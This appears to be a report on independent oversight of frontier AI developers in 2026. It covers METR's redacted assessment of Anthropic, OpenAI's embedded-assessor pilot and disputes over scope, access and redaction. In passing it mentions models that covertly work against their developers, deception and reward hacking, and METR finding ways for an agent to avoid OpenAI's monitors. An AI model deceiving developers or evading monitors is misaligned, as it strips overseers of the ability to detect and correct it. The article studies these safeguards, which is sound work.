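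Readers still cannot check METR's own reasoning properly. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different view.

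On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers observed or expected acceleration, so both grounds count.

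The timing suggests, but does not prove, that METR's work influenced the announcement. Anthropic also had three more months of data than in August, and the risk of lawsuits for misleading investors in such a filing is a strong reason to be careful about a close call. The announcement may make outside review compulsory. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and if Anthropic concludes that a model in it has crossed the threshold, a heavily redacted version of the report will need an outside reviewer. Anthropic could still argue that only its future models will cross the threshold.

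### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has chosen to bring outsiders into the company while it develops its models. The main argument for this comes from *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Outside evaluators often used to receive a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo argued that tests at that stage could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator cannot learn about those by testing only the model.

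In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a more limited pilot with four organisations.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred while staff were using the models, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so the team has something definite to check.

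METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

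Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the rules in the most detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly.

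The rules on staff interviews are stricter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (which the company calls *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently.

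Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo can verify it in the logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot find the logs, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it has to leave out the engineer's account. The rule is defensible because one employee may be mistaken and a company should be able to correct errors. But staff are often an assessor's only source for the facts that OpenAI would least like to confirm.

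To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI requires disclosures and cooling-off periods. It also approves each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. The screening protects OpenAI's secrets but gives the company some say over who assesses it. Goodfire shows how hard it can be to keep an assessor separate from the company. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose client may want to buy it has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that client.

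The assessors can publish their findings, within limits. Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that the company had misjudged a risk.

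### Who controls the check?

All these arrangements need the consent of the company under review, and critics object that this lets the company shape the result. It can choose what the assessors examine, decide whether they get enough money and access to do it, and remove evidence from what they publish.

Scope is the most serious concern in OpenAI's pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, which matters because interviews help assessors find problems they did not know to look for. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to talk to more staff.

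The assessors have some freedom within their scopes. METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and Transluce will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. A refusal then becomes evidence, and a company that refused often would look worse. But an assessor can't report a refusal of access it never requested, and if the worst problem is in a different training run, METR may never think to ask for it. Financial auditors have less of this difficulty because accounting standards, not the client, determine what they must examine.

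METR took no money from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and a place to work. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but evaluators still depend on access, because without it they can no longer do their best-known work. METR's record suggests that an evaluator can be candid anyway. It publicly disputed Anthropic's assessment in early November, and OpenAI named it as an assessor eleven days later. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. This outside check changed OpenAI's practice, and the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

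Redactions are hard to object to in principle, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would increase the risk that METR was measuring. But for the same reason, the most concerning evidence is often the easiest to justify withholding. The right to disclose redactions helps by letting METR's readers know that the missing evidence mattered, though they still can't tell whether it would have convinced them.

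A second evaluator with the same access would help more. Readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion that two independent groups reached from the same redacted evidence, and a disagreement would show them that the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's policy allows for several reviewers, but it also allows a report to be divided among them by subject, so each section may have only one reviewer.

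Another gap is that OpenAI's assessors will mostly check its evidence, not its release decisions. They may find out whether the alignment tests are sound or whether a training run rewarded deception. Their announced tasks don't cover whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a launch, what its members disagreed about, or why the chief executive accepted the remaining risk. An auditor under the White House Accord could examine those questions, but only if the company hands over the records.

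Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. This is a real danger because release decisions can come quickly. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, released it, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. An assessment that takes four months, plus time for redactions and fixes, could easily appear after the company has replaced the models it covers. To influence a release, assessors would need to give the Safety and Security Committee their preliminary findings while it could still ask for a delay.
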